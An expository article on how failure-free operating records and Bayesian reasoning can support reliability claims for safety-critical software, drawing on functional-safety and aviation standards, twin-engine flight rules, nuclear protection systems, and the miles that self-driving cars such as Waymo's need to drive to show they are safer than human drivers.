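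IEC is revising the rules. The German committee responsible for the software part of IEC 61508 considered the 2010 criteria inappropriate, and Ladkin hoped that his work with Littlewood would help to replace Annex D. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) still listed it as in development, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new Annex D has revised wording, explanations and examples. Its title is "Statistical evaluation techniques for in service software elements" in the draft that national committees received in February 2025, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). The draft includes a section on when an operating history is a useful guide to future use, and another on examples of difficulties with the statistics.

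The software part of the new edition also incorporates a 2016 specification on reusing existing software and, according to IEC, extends it to the two highest levels. IEC (2026) has clarified in the general part how artificial intelligence falls within the scope, and has limited the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis.

### Cars and airborne software

ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, also allows proven-in-use claims, but at a confidence level of only 70%. The formula in the standard, as Analog Devices explains it, is

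*t*(service) = *t*(MTTF) · χ²(CL; 2*f* + 2) / 2

where *t*(MTTF) is the mean time to failure that the supplier wants to demonstrate, *f* is the number of failures seen and χ² is a value from a standard statistical table at confidence level CL. With no failures and 95% confidence, χ²/2 is 3.0, which is the rule of three. At 70% it is 1.2, so a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 12 million hours and not 30 million.

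The strictest automotive grade, ASIL D, has a limit of one incident per billion hours, and showing that a component meets it with 70% confidence takes 1.2 billion failure-free hours. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would accumulate these hours in three years. At this confidence level, a component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 30% chance of passing, compared with 5% under a 95% rule. With 95% confidence, the same hours would support a limit of only about one incident per 400 million hours. Analog Devices notes that the calculation supports a claim about systematic failures in IEC 61508, while in ISO 26262 it covers random and systematic failures together.

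Aviation regulators do not use such failure rates to approve software. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, states that developing software to a certain level does not give it a failure rate that engineers can use as they would use one for hardware. An applicant may still offer "product service history" in place of some of the usual development evidence. The regulator then considers how well the applicant controlled versions and reported problems, how stable the software has been, whether the earlier environment is relevant, and which errors occurred. A proven-in-use claim raises largely the same questions, but here good answers earn credit towards the standard's objectives rather than establishing a failure rate per hour. According to Daniels and Tudor, industry is pressing for wider use of service history, and the bodies behind the standard have told a committee to write guidance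 on it, including for commercial and open-source software.

Daniels and Tudor oppose the use of service history for individual products, but they rely on it to argue that DO-178C works. They cite nearly thirty years of operation with that standard and its predecessor, by a fleet that had grown to 27,012 commercial jets. In that time, nobody attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to a failure of software developed under these standards to implement its requirements correctly. Because this record covers a development method used across many different programs, it provides little evidence about any one of them.

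A proven-in-use claim also depends on what counts as a failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, the software met its requirements, which called for trimming the nose fully down after a sensor failed. Daniels and Tudor treat these accidents as failures of the requirements. That is reasonable for measuring how well programmers follow a specification, but an estimate of the risk that software will cause a crash should include them.

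### Long flights on two engines

Regulators have been more willing to use operating statistics for aircraft engines. American rules long kept most twin-engined airliners within an hour's flying time of an airport, in case an engine stopped. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration began to approve routes up to two hours from an airport, and in 1988 up to three, for aircraft whose engines had a good enough record. To qualify through service experience, the worldwide fleet of a given combination of aircraft and engine normally has to accumulate at least 250,000 engine-hours. Its rate of in-flight shutdowns must be no more than 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for two-hour routes, 0.02 for three-hour routes and 0.01 for longer ones.

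These shutdowns happen often enough to count. At the three-hour limit, there would be five on average in 250,000 engine-hours, and a crew is unlikely to overlook one. The regulators compare the observed rate with the limit, a less strict test than comparing an upper confidence bound. Five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours give a 95% upper bound of 0.042 per 1,000 engine-hours, about twice the permitted rate. But the count continues after approval, and airlines must investigate if the rate rises, much as Thomas proposed for software.

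The rules are meant to prevent the loss of both engines far from an airport, which is much too rare to measure in this way. Engineers can calculate its probability from the rate of single-engine shutdowns. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that one of the two engines shuts down during a ten-hour flight is about 1 in 2,500. The chance that the other shuts down during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. Multiplying these gives about 1 in 40 million flights.

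The multiplication is valid only if the engines fail independently. Contaminated fuel, or a mechanic making the same mistake on both engines, can stop both. Counting single shutdowns does not rule out such shared causes, so the rules for long flights also restrict airlines from having the same person do the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit.

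## Limits of a record for very rare failures, and what prior evidence adds

Civil aviation has a numerical target for events as rare as the loss of both engines. Any failure condition that could cause a fatal accident in a large passenger aircraft should occur less than once per billion flying hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from the broader goal that all the systems on an aircraft together should cause less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a typical large aircraft has about 100 such failure conditions, each may account for a hundredth of that rate.

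At the target failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of suffering a particular catastrophic failure over 30 years, according to a calculation that Littlewood and Strigini cite. They consider this a reasonable requirement for one critical system among many, but they doubt whether anyone could show, before an aircraft enters service, that complex software meets it.

### Testing for a billion hours

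By the rule of three, 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour requires three billion failure-free hours. A single unit running continuously would need about 342,000 years to accumulate them, and a thousand units would need about 342 years.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a slightly stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. If a system only just met that target, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

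Faster testing helps only when the system rarely receives inputs in real operation. If testing one input takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month could reach the same target in 16 days, because a ten-hour mission contains hardly any inputs. A system that receives one input a day would need about 16 months. A flight control system handles at least ten inputs a second, so it would again need 1.14 million years. Testers also have to check whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

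### Extrapolating from corrected faults

Reliability growth models are meant to draw more information from a short test by using the failures that testers find and correct during development. As faults disappear, the time between failures gets longer. The models fit a curve to this trend and estimate how reliable the program is after the latest correction.

Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a command and control system that had failed 40 times in 6,380 seconds of running. The model's estimate of the mean time to the next failure was then 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, the estimate was 1,054 seconds, less than four times as long after nearly twelve times as much testing.

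Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults become harder to find and removing them makes less difference. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program can contain many such faults and still pass any test that a developer could practically run.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the early progress of six experimental programs, assuming that each correction would keep cutting the failure probability by the same factor. One program would reach the aviation target after testers had removed 23 faults, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. For the other five, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

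The final correction may also have introduced a new fault, and the earlier trend contains no information about that. This problem applies to modest targets too. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers it the most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software. He recommends treating the corrected program as a new one and counting only its operation since the correction.

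### Several versions of the same program

Hardware engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining ordinary parts. Developers can try the same with software by having separate teams write three versions of a program from one specification. The system then acts on the output that at least two versions agree on.

Suppose each version fails on one execution in a million, a rate that testers could feasibly demonstrate. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together on about three executions in a trillion. At one execution a second, this is about one system failure per 100 million hours. But Butler and Finelli stress that the calculation is not valid without independence. The chance of a system failure in any hour could then be anything from zero to about 1%.

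Real programs do not fail independently. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of one program, and versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes, and another is that some inputs are harder for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on a tenth of these, and no version ever fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, so independence would imply that two particular versions fail together on one in a million. They actually fail together on one in 10,000, even if the two teams had no contact.

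Further experiments can't settle whether much better programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once per 100,000 hours. If the versions are independent, simultaneous failures should occur about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually occur once in 10 million hours, the system is about a thousand times worse than its designers believe, yet a test lasting 100 years would most likely contain no simultaneous failure. Extra versions do make a system more reliable, but the direct way to find out by how much is to test the complete system for as long as before.

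### Where the limit lies

Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their basic message but were unhappy with two ways others had used it. One was the argument that because nobody could demonstrate 10⁻⁹, regulators were right to certify software by its development methods without asking for a probability. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that a low figure for confidence is useful to a regulator.

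Others have cited the paper for a fixed limit on what can be demonstrated, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand, but it contains no such limit. The lowest failure probability an assessor can demonstrate depends on the system and the testing budget. Cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests possible. With enough simulated demands, the main doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the test equipment detects every failure.

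For many protection systems, testing can support a claim that the probability of failure is 10⁻⁴ per demand. According to Littlewood, 99% confidence requires about 46,000 failure-free demands (4.6/10⁻⁴). If each simulated demand takes a minute, the test lasts about a month. The simulated demands have to match the plant's operational profile.

This level was the original requirement for the main protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station that went through licensing in the early 1990s. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recall in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant then found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Regulators accepted the 10⁻³ figure on the basis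 of the development process and an analysis of the code. Testers ran the software through a long series of representative demands only after the station had its licence, and the results supported 10⁻³ with high confidence.

Requirements have since become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B as a whole needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand. For the UK EPR, a newer British reactor design, the figure was 10⁻⁹, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no matching progress in the ability to demonstrate such low probabilities.

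### An even chance of lasting as long again

To calculate the chance that a system will survive its next period of use, an assessor needs a prior, because an upper bound on the failure rate does not directly give that chance. Littlewood and Strigini show what follows from a prior that represents almost no knowledge, in which every failure rate λ is equally plausible.

Suppose that the system has run for *t*₀ hours without failure. At a rate of λ, the chance of this is e^(−λ*t*₀), so high rates are now less plausible than low ones. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives λ the distribution *t*₀ · e^(−λ*t*₀). The chance of surviving another *t* hours is the average of e^(−λ*t*) over this distribution:

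∫ e^(−λ*t*) · *t*₀ · e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. When *t* equals *t*₀, the result is one half. A system with 1,000 failure-free hours therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. It has a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. For a 99% chance of surviving some future period, the record has to be 99 times as long as that period.

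Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, so they also consider an assessor with real knowledge, who wants even odds that the system will last a million hours but can test it for only 1,000. They look for priors that would give those odds after a test without failures. In one of the least demanding examples, the assessor has to start with a 46% chance that the system will last a million hours, and the test raises this to 50%. Nearly all the assessor's confidence therefore predates the test and has to be justified by other means.

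### Priors when there are no events

Winkler and colleagues show that when there are no events, the result depends heavily on which standard "noninformative" prior an analyst picks, even though these priors are designed to influence the result as little as possible. With plenty of data, the choice hardly matters.

In their example, a new contrast agent had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. Under a uniform prior, in which all probabilities between 0 and 1 are equally plausible, there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 1.8%, which is practically the same as the rule of three gives. Under the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, the figure is about 1.1%. Other priors of the same family put still more weight near 0 and 1 and can make the figure arbitrarily small. The 167 patients practically rule out a risk near 1 but can't distinguish between very small risks, so the answer depends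 heavily on how much weight the prior puts close to zero. All of these priors also imply, before any patient is observed, a 50% chance that more than half of all patients will have a serious reaction, which no radiologist would believe.

Winkler and colleagues recommend using what experts know. In their illustration, an expert expects the new agent's risk to be about the same as the old one's, 0.15%, and is 95% sure that it is below 0.75%. They fit a beta distribution to these two statements. After 167 patients without a reaction, the expected risk falls to 0.022%, and there is a 95% chance that the true risk is below 0.11%.

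This change is suspiciously large, because so short a record is only weak evidence that the new agent is safer than the old one. The cause is the fitted curve, which implies better than even odds that the risk is below one in 100 million, a claim the expert never made. Two sensible statements were not enough to determine a whole distribution, so the rest came from the formula.

Exaggerating the risk to be safe does not reliably help, as the newborn's screening result showed. Winkler and his co-authors conclude that analysts should describe their uncertainty about each input honestly with a full distribution, instead of choosing a pessimistic number. This advice is sound for a doctor who has to weigh two kinds of error, but a safety regulator usually worries more about one kind and may not trust any expert to supply a full distribution.

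### Conservative Bayesian inference

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs that evidence can justify. An analyst then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the least favourable conclusion any of them allows.

*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) applies it to a single belief, the probability *q* that the system is fault-free. A fault-free system contains no fault that could cause the kind of failure in question, so it will never fail in that way. The assessor makes no claim about how often the system fails if it does have such a fault.

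Suppose that the system has handled *t* demands without failure and will face another *t*. The two authors prove that the least favourable prior gives a faulty system one particular failure probability *p*, with no spread around it. Let *s* = (1 − *p*)ᵗ be the chance that a faulty system gets through one such period. The chance of getting through the first period is *q* + (1 − *q*)*s*, and the chance of getting through both is *q* + (1 − *q*)*s*². Given a clean first period, the chance of a clean second one is therefore

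[*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*²] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*]

If *s* is close to 0, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already, so the clean record shows that this one is fault-free. If *s* is close to 1, even a faulty system hardly ever fails. The lowest value lies somewhere in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 − *q*)*s*² + 2*qs* − *q* = 0

and so *s* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*). Putting this back into the fraction gives a worst-case chance of survival of 2*s*, or

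2√*q* / (1 + √*q*)

This is 97% for *q* = 0.9, 83% for *q* = 0.5 and 48% for *q* = 0.1. The results agree with Strigini and Povyakalo's figures for a safety-critical system in a fleet of cars. After one year without a failure, the chance of another failure-free year is above 80% for *q* = 0.5 and above 95% for *q* = 0.9, if the fleet stays the same size. A more general solution in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) also reduces to 2*s* when the past and future periods are equal.

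For *q* = 0.5 and a record of 1,000 demands, the least favourable value of *p* is about 0.0009, which means a faulty system fails about once in 1,100 demands. At that rate, a clean record would be unsurprising, but a failure in the next 1,000 demands would still be likely.

The same method works for future periods of other lengths. For comparison, the last row of this table shows Littlewood and Strigini's prior, under which all failure rates are equally plausible.

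| Probability of being fault-free | Next period a tenth as long as the record | Equally long | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.6% | 97% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 83% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 48% | 16% |
| All rates equally plausible | 91% | 50% | 9% |

Over a long future, the chance of survival falls towards *q* but never below it, whereas in the last row it falls towards zero. A belief in fault-freeness is therefore most valuable for systems that will run far longer than anyone can test them. With *q* = 0.1 and an equally long future, the worst-case chance of survival is slightly below the 50% in the last row, so the prior meant to represent ignorance is not the most cautious one available.

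A prior can look much more pessimistic than it is. Suppose an analyst keeps *q* = 0.5 but treats every failure probability as equally plausible if the system is faulty. On average, a faulty system would then fail on half of its demands, and almost any system that bad would fail within the first few. After 1,000 successes, the analyst is therefore nearly certain that there is no fault, and the chance of another 1,000 is 99.95%, compared with 83% in the worst case for the same *q*.

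### Other beliefs, and records with failures

An assessor who won't say that a complex system could be fault-free may still state some confidence in a bound on its failure probability. At Sizewell B, some of the reasoning seemed to be that people who were fairly confident in a bound of 10⁻⁴ could safely treat 10⁻³ as the true value. Bishop and colleagues examined whether such an argument can ever be valid.

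In their example, an expert is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 0.0005. In the worst case, the remaining 1% belongs to a system that always fails, so the chance of failure on the next demand is about 0.0105, or 21 times the expert's figure. Just 50 failure-free demands reduce this worst-case chance to 0.00057, since a system that always fails would have failed on the first demand. Further success brings it closer to 0.0005 but never below, because the expert hasn't said how far below 0.0005 the true value might be, and the worst case therefore puts it at 0.0005. If the expert also gives even a small probability that the system is fault-free, enough failure-free demands can bring the worst-case chance below 0.0005.

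Salako and Muhammad show how much of a conventional result can come from the parts of a prior that nobody has justified. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough for a 99% chance of surviving the next 46. They then kept only three statements from that prior:

- how likely the failure probability is to be below one in a million
- how likely it is to be between one in a million and one in 10,000
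- how likely it is to be higher

With nothing else specified, the number of demands needed rises to 46,861. In the other examples without failures, it is between about 39,000 and 52,000. The shape of the uniform prior within the three ranges had reduced the number needed by more than 40,000.

The same authors compare two ways to treat the record after a fault is corrected. Littlewood and Wright had shown in 1997 that keeping the failure in the record and assuming the correction changed nothing is more cautious than discarding the record and starting again. If the software failed on demand 100, starting again would require another 4,602 successes, or 4,702 demands in all. Keeping the failure in the record requires 9,229 demands in total under the uniform prior, and 52,320 with only the three statements.

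If *q* is the assessor's only stated belief, a single failure invalidates the argument. The failure shows that the system was not fault-free, and the assessor has stated no limit on how often a faulty system fails, so the worst-case chance of future survival drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage, because when a product with a reputation for being free of design faults fails because of one, people normally withdraw it and investigate. An assessor who wants to continue after a failure needs a further belief, such as confidence that even a faulty version would rarely fail.

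The worst-case prior also depends on which probability is being calculated. The prior that gives the lowest chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands differs from the one that gives the highest chance of failure on the next demand, so each probability needs its own calculation. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a cautious figure for a single demand to calculate the chance of surviving many.

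A cautious prior also cannot make up for a record that lacks important detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car's planned movement is safe. It can brake needlessly or fail to brake when it should, and a log may include the number of errors but not their type. They found that assessors who try to use such a log conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Related work has found that even small departures from independence between demands can change the result significantly. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the method to do without the independence assumption.

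### What could justify a probability of fault-freeness

The idea of using the probability that software has no fault capable of causing a given failure goes back at least to *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998). The aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft a 90% chance of avoiding a particular catastrophic failure for 30 years. A 90% probability that the software has no fault capable of causing that failure gives at least the same chance, without anyone having to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹. This probability also remains valid if some inputs become more frequent, provided that the range of inputs and the required responses stay the same.

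*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) argues that airliner software certification really works this way. Reviewers check requirements and code for faults and do not measure failure rates. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical of the four levels the paper lists. According to the paper, meeting more objectives gives a certifier more confidence that the software is fault-free.

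Passengers would still want some protection if there is a fault. Suppose *q* is 0.9 and an aircraft type has completed 1,000 test flights. If it makes 10,000 flights in its first six months of service, the table gives a worst-case chance of 93% that the software will cause no catastrophe in that time. If all goes well, the record grows to 11,000 flights, and the worst-case chance of another 11,000 clean flights is 97%. Rushby and his co-authors call this "bootstrapping". Early in service the fleet is small, so a certifier needs confidence only in the next few months. The guarantee for the next six months improves further only once the fleet's past flights far outnumber its upcoming ones.

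Finding a defensible value for *q* is harder than the arithmetic. One source is the record of the development process. Suppose a company has used the same method for ten similar products and all ten proved fault-free. An observer who knew nothing else would put the chance that the next one is fault-free at 11/12, or 92%, by the formula (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). It would take 98 such products to reach 99%. Few companies have built that many, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no accepted way to measure whether two software projects are similar enough to compare.

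Verification can provide another estimate. If developers typically leave two relevant faults in a program of a certain kind, and a checking method finds 95% of them, an average of 0.1 faults will remain. Under a Poisson model, the chance that none remains is about 90%. This calculation assumes that the method is equally good at finding every fault. The result is too optimistic if checkers miss the same faults that programmers do.

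Both approaches rely on knowing which past products had no faults. Nobody can know this for certain, because a product may run for decades without receiving the input that would make it fail. Strigini and Povyakalo propose replacing "fault-free" with "has a failure probability extremely close to zero", which a long record can support. For a new product with a much shorter working life, this change has little effect on the result.

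Formal proof seems the most promising source of prior evidence for small programs. But a proof can contain an error, or correctly establish that the program meets a wrong specification. A regulator would want to know how often "proved" properties turn out to be false in practice. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting this information, even though the tools had improved and were much more widely used. Rushby and his co-authors proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail because of a certain kind of error, then comparing the answers with the number of systems that had actually run without such failures.

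A modest value of *q* can still be useful if the system's design takes advantage of it. Sizewell B has complex software backed up by much simpler hardware. Littlewood considers a system of this kind in which the main software fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that the backup has a design fault. He pessimistically assumes that a faulty backup fails on every demand that defeats the main software. If whether the backup has a fault is independent of whether the main software fails, the chance that both fail on a demand is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or one in a million. Demonstrating this directly with 99% confidence would take 4.6 million failure-free demands. Demonstrating the main software's failure rate takes 46,000, and the backup may be simple enough for engineers to examine completely.

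## Autonomous vehicles and the miles needed to show safety

Makers of self-driving cars have an easier safety target than makers of airliners, since the usual standard is the human driver. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. But deaths are too rare for a small test fleet to measure their rate. By the end of 2015, Google's experimental cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would average 0.014 deaths.

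In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles autonomous vehicles would need to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their answers range from 1.6 million to 215 billion miles, depending on which events testers count and what they want to show.

### Three calculations

Testers need the fewest miles if they only want to show that a fleet is no more deadly than human drivers, and if nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as an independent trial. If *R* is the chance of driving one mile without a death and *C* is the required confidence, the number of miles is

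*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln *R*

Autonomous vehicles would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. This figure again comes from the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A large fleet will probably have some deaths even if it is safe, so testers may prefer to estimate the death rate itself. The relative error of a count shrinks with the square root of the count. For a relative precision δ, they therefore need (*z*/δ)² deaths, where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Dividing by the expected death rate λ gives the distance:

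*n* = (*z*/δ)² / λ

Estimating the death rate of autonomous vehicles to within 20% requires observing 96 deaths. If they kill people at the same rate as human drivers, this takes 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

The remaining calculation is for testers who want to show that the fleet is better than human drivers. With *H* as the human death rate and λ as the fleet's true rate,

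*n* = λ · (*z* / (*H* − λ))²

Here *z* is 1.645 because the test looks for a difference in only one direction. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would need to drive about 5 billion miles, and would then have only a 50% chance of passing, because chance is as likely to raise its death count as to lower it. To raise the probability of passing, called the test's power, to 80%, testers add 0.842 to *z*, which increases the distance to 11 billion miles.

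| Miles needed, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To bound the rate at the human level, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate a rate at the human level to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

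The "billions of miles" often cited from this study are the distances needed to estimate the death rate precisely or to detect a small improvement in it. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. All these figures are based on a known, fixed death rate for human drivers, although that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, called the 400-year figure "just silly" on the system safety mailing list. He pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock asked whether test-driving could justify mass use before it begins. It is easier to judge a fleet that has already driven on a large scale. Aviation regulators can see from accident statistics that most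 airliner types turned out to be safe, but they have to certify a new type before it has any statistics.

### Fleets much safer than human drivers

The formula for showing an improvement gives too few miles for a very safe fleet. If the fleet has 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula gives 78 million miles. But testers need 275 million even if nobody dies, which is the best possible record. In 78 million miles, human drivers would average 0.85 deaths, and 43% of the time they would have none.

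The error comes from approximating the number of deaths with a normal distribution. Kalra and Paddock recommend this only when testers expect more than 30 events, and the fleet in this example would average 0.17 deaths. Their formula meets this condition for improvements of up to about 23%. For improvements above about 60%, it gives fewer miles than the 275-million minimum. Allowing for 80% power raises the 78 million miles to 177 million, which is still too low.

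The Poisson limits used for the hospital's complications give a valid test. If testers allow no deaths in 275 million miles, a fleet that is 80% safer than human drivers has a 55% chance of passing. If they allow two deaths in 578 million miles, it has an 87% chance. Such a fleet therefore needs hundreds of millions of miles, not billions, to show that it is safer.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

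Waymo, which began as Google's project, now has a record of roughly this size. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million three months earlier, so the fleet covers about nine times as many miles as RAND's hypothetical hundred cars would in the same time.

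Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of fault. The percentages and differences it publishes imply the following counts:

| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| A serious injury or a death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

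One of the three most serious crashes happened in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. With three events, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is 7.75, which gives an upper limit of 2.9 per 100 million miles, compared with a human benchmark of about 21. If the benchmark is correct, Waymo's rate of serious crashes is at least 87% lower with 95% confidence. The benchmark would have to be more than seven times too high for these data to no longer show an improvement.

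The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169. A car can do less to avoid being hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved an injury or an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In another 24, somebody hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction or ran into a moving one. Waymo's own mistakes were mostly stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

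### Deaths

Waymo does not report a separate result for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles for that result to be statistically significant. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, counts two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles, neither of which Waymo directly caused. One was a seven-car crash in San Francisco. The other happened in Arizona in September 2025, when a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned off the road to park, and the impact threw the rider in front of another vehicle.

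Both crashes belong in the category of serious injury or death, which contains only three crashes. The record through June can therefore include at most one more fatal crash, unless Waymo could not obtain the police report for another and left its severity as "unknown". CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a further death in Dallas in August, too late for these figures.

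Counting deaths that Waymo did not cause is fair because the human benchmark also includes every driver involved in a crash. An analyst who removed Waymo's blameless crashes would have to remove those of human drivers too.

Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo had a higher death rate per mile than the average American driver. Waymo's rate was two deaths in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, while the national figure is about one per 80 million. But the two rates count deaths differently. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, killing one person. National statistics would show one death in 200 miles. If the cars belonged to different companies, each company would report one death in 100 miles. Waymo's figure includes every death in a crash that involved one of its cars, so it should be compared with how often a human-driven car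 is involved in a fatal crash.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) report in *Rise of the machines* that human drivers in four of Waymo's urban areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 involvements per 100 million miles, or one per 45 million. Waymo had two in 127 million miles. Its rate was lower, but human drivers would have averaged 2.8 involvements over the same distance, so a count of two is very little evidence that Waymo was either safer or less safe.

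The choice of unit also halves the distance that Waymo needs to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the human one:

| Fatal events in the record | Miles needed at 1.09 deaths per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 involvements per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

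Waymo's cars had two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, which puts the upper bound on their fatal crash rate at 2.3 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would have a record this good about 6% of the time. At its recent pace, Waymo would have passed 286 million miles in July 2026.

Passing that mark would not have settled the matter. Waymo publishes two-sided intervals, which require 328 million miles after two fatal crashes. An analyst who repeats the test with each update and stops at the first success also has more than a 5% chance of error, because each repeat is another chance to pass by luck. The rate of 2.2 also includes many fast roads. About half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or lower, compared with 8% of the crashes involving human drivers.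 If human drivers have fewer fatal crashes per mile on the streets that Waymo uses, Waymo needs more miles.

The 95% drop in serious injuries is the strongest part of Waymo's record, but it doesn't show that deaths have fallen as much. Among human drivers, roughly one in ten crashes with a serious injury or a death is fatal, while at least two of Waymo's three such crashes were. This difference could easily be due to chance.

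Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that a clear comparison with human drivers would require around 2 billion miles. With the rate of 2.2 in RAND's formula, 2 billion miles gives an 80% chance of detecting a 31% reduction in fatal crashes. Waymo would need more than eight years to drive that far at its present pace.

### An independent comparison

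In January 2026, Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had not seen any unbiased and transparent analysis of self-driving cars' safety. Six months later, Teoh and colleagues published their analysis for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers.

The three researchers used crash reports that companies must send to the federal regulator. Until 2025, these included scrapes that no human driver would report. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymos without a human driver.

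Those 64 crashes happened over 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes. It had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have averaged only 1.1 over that distance.

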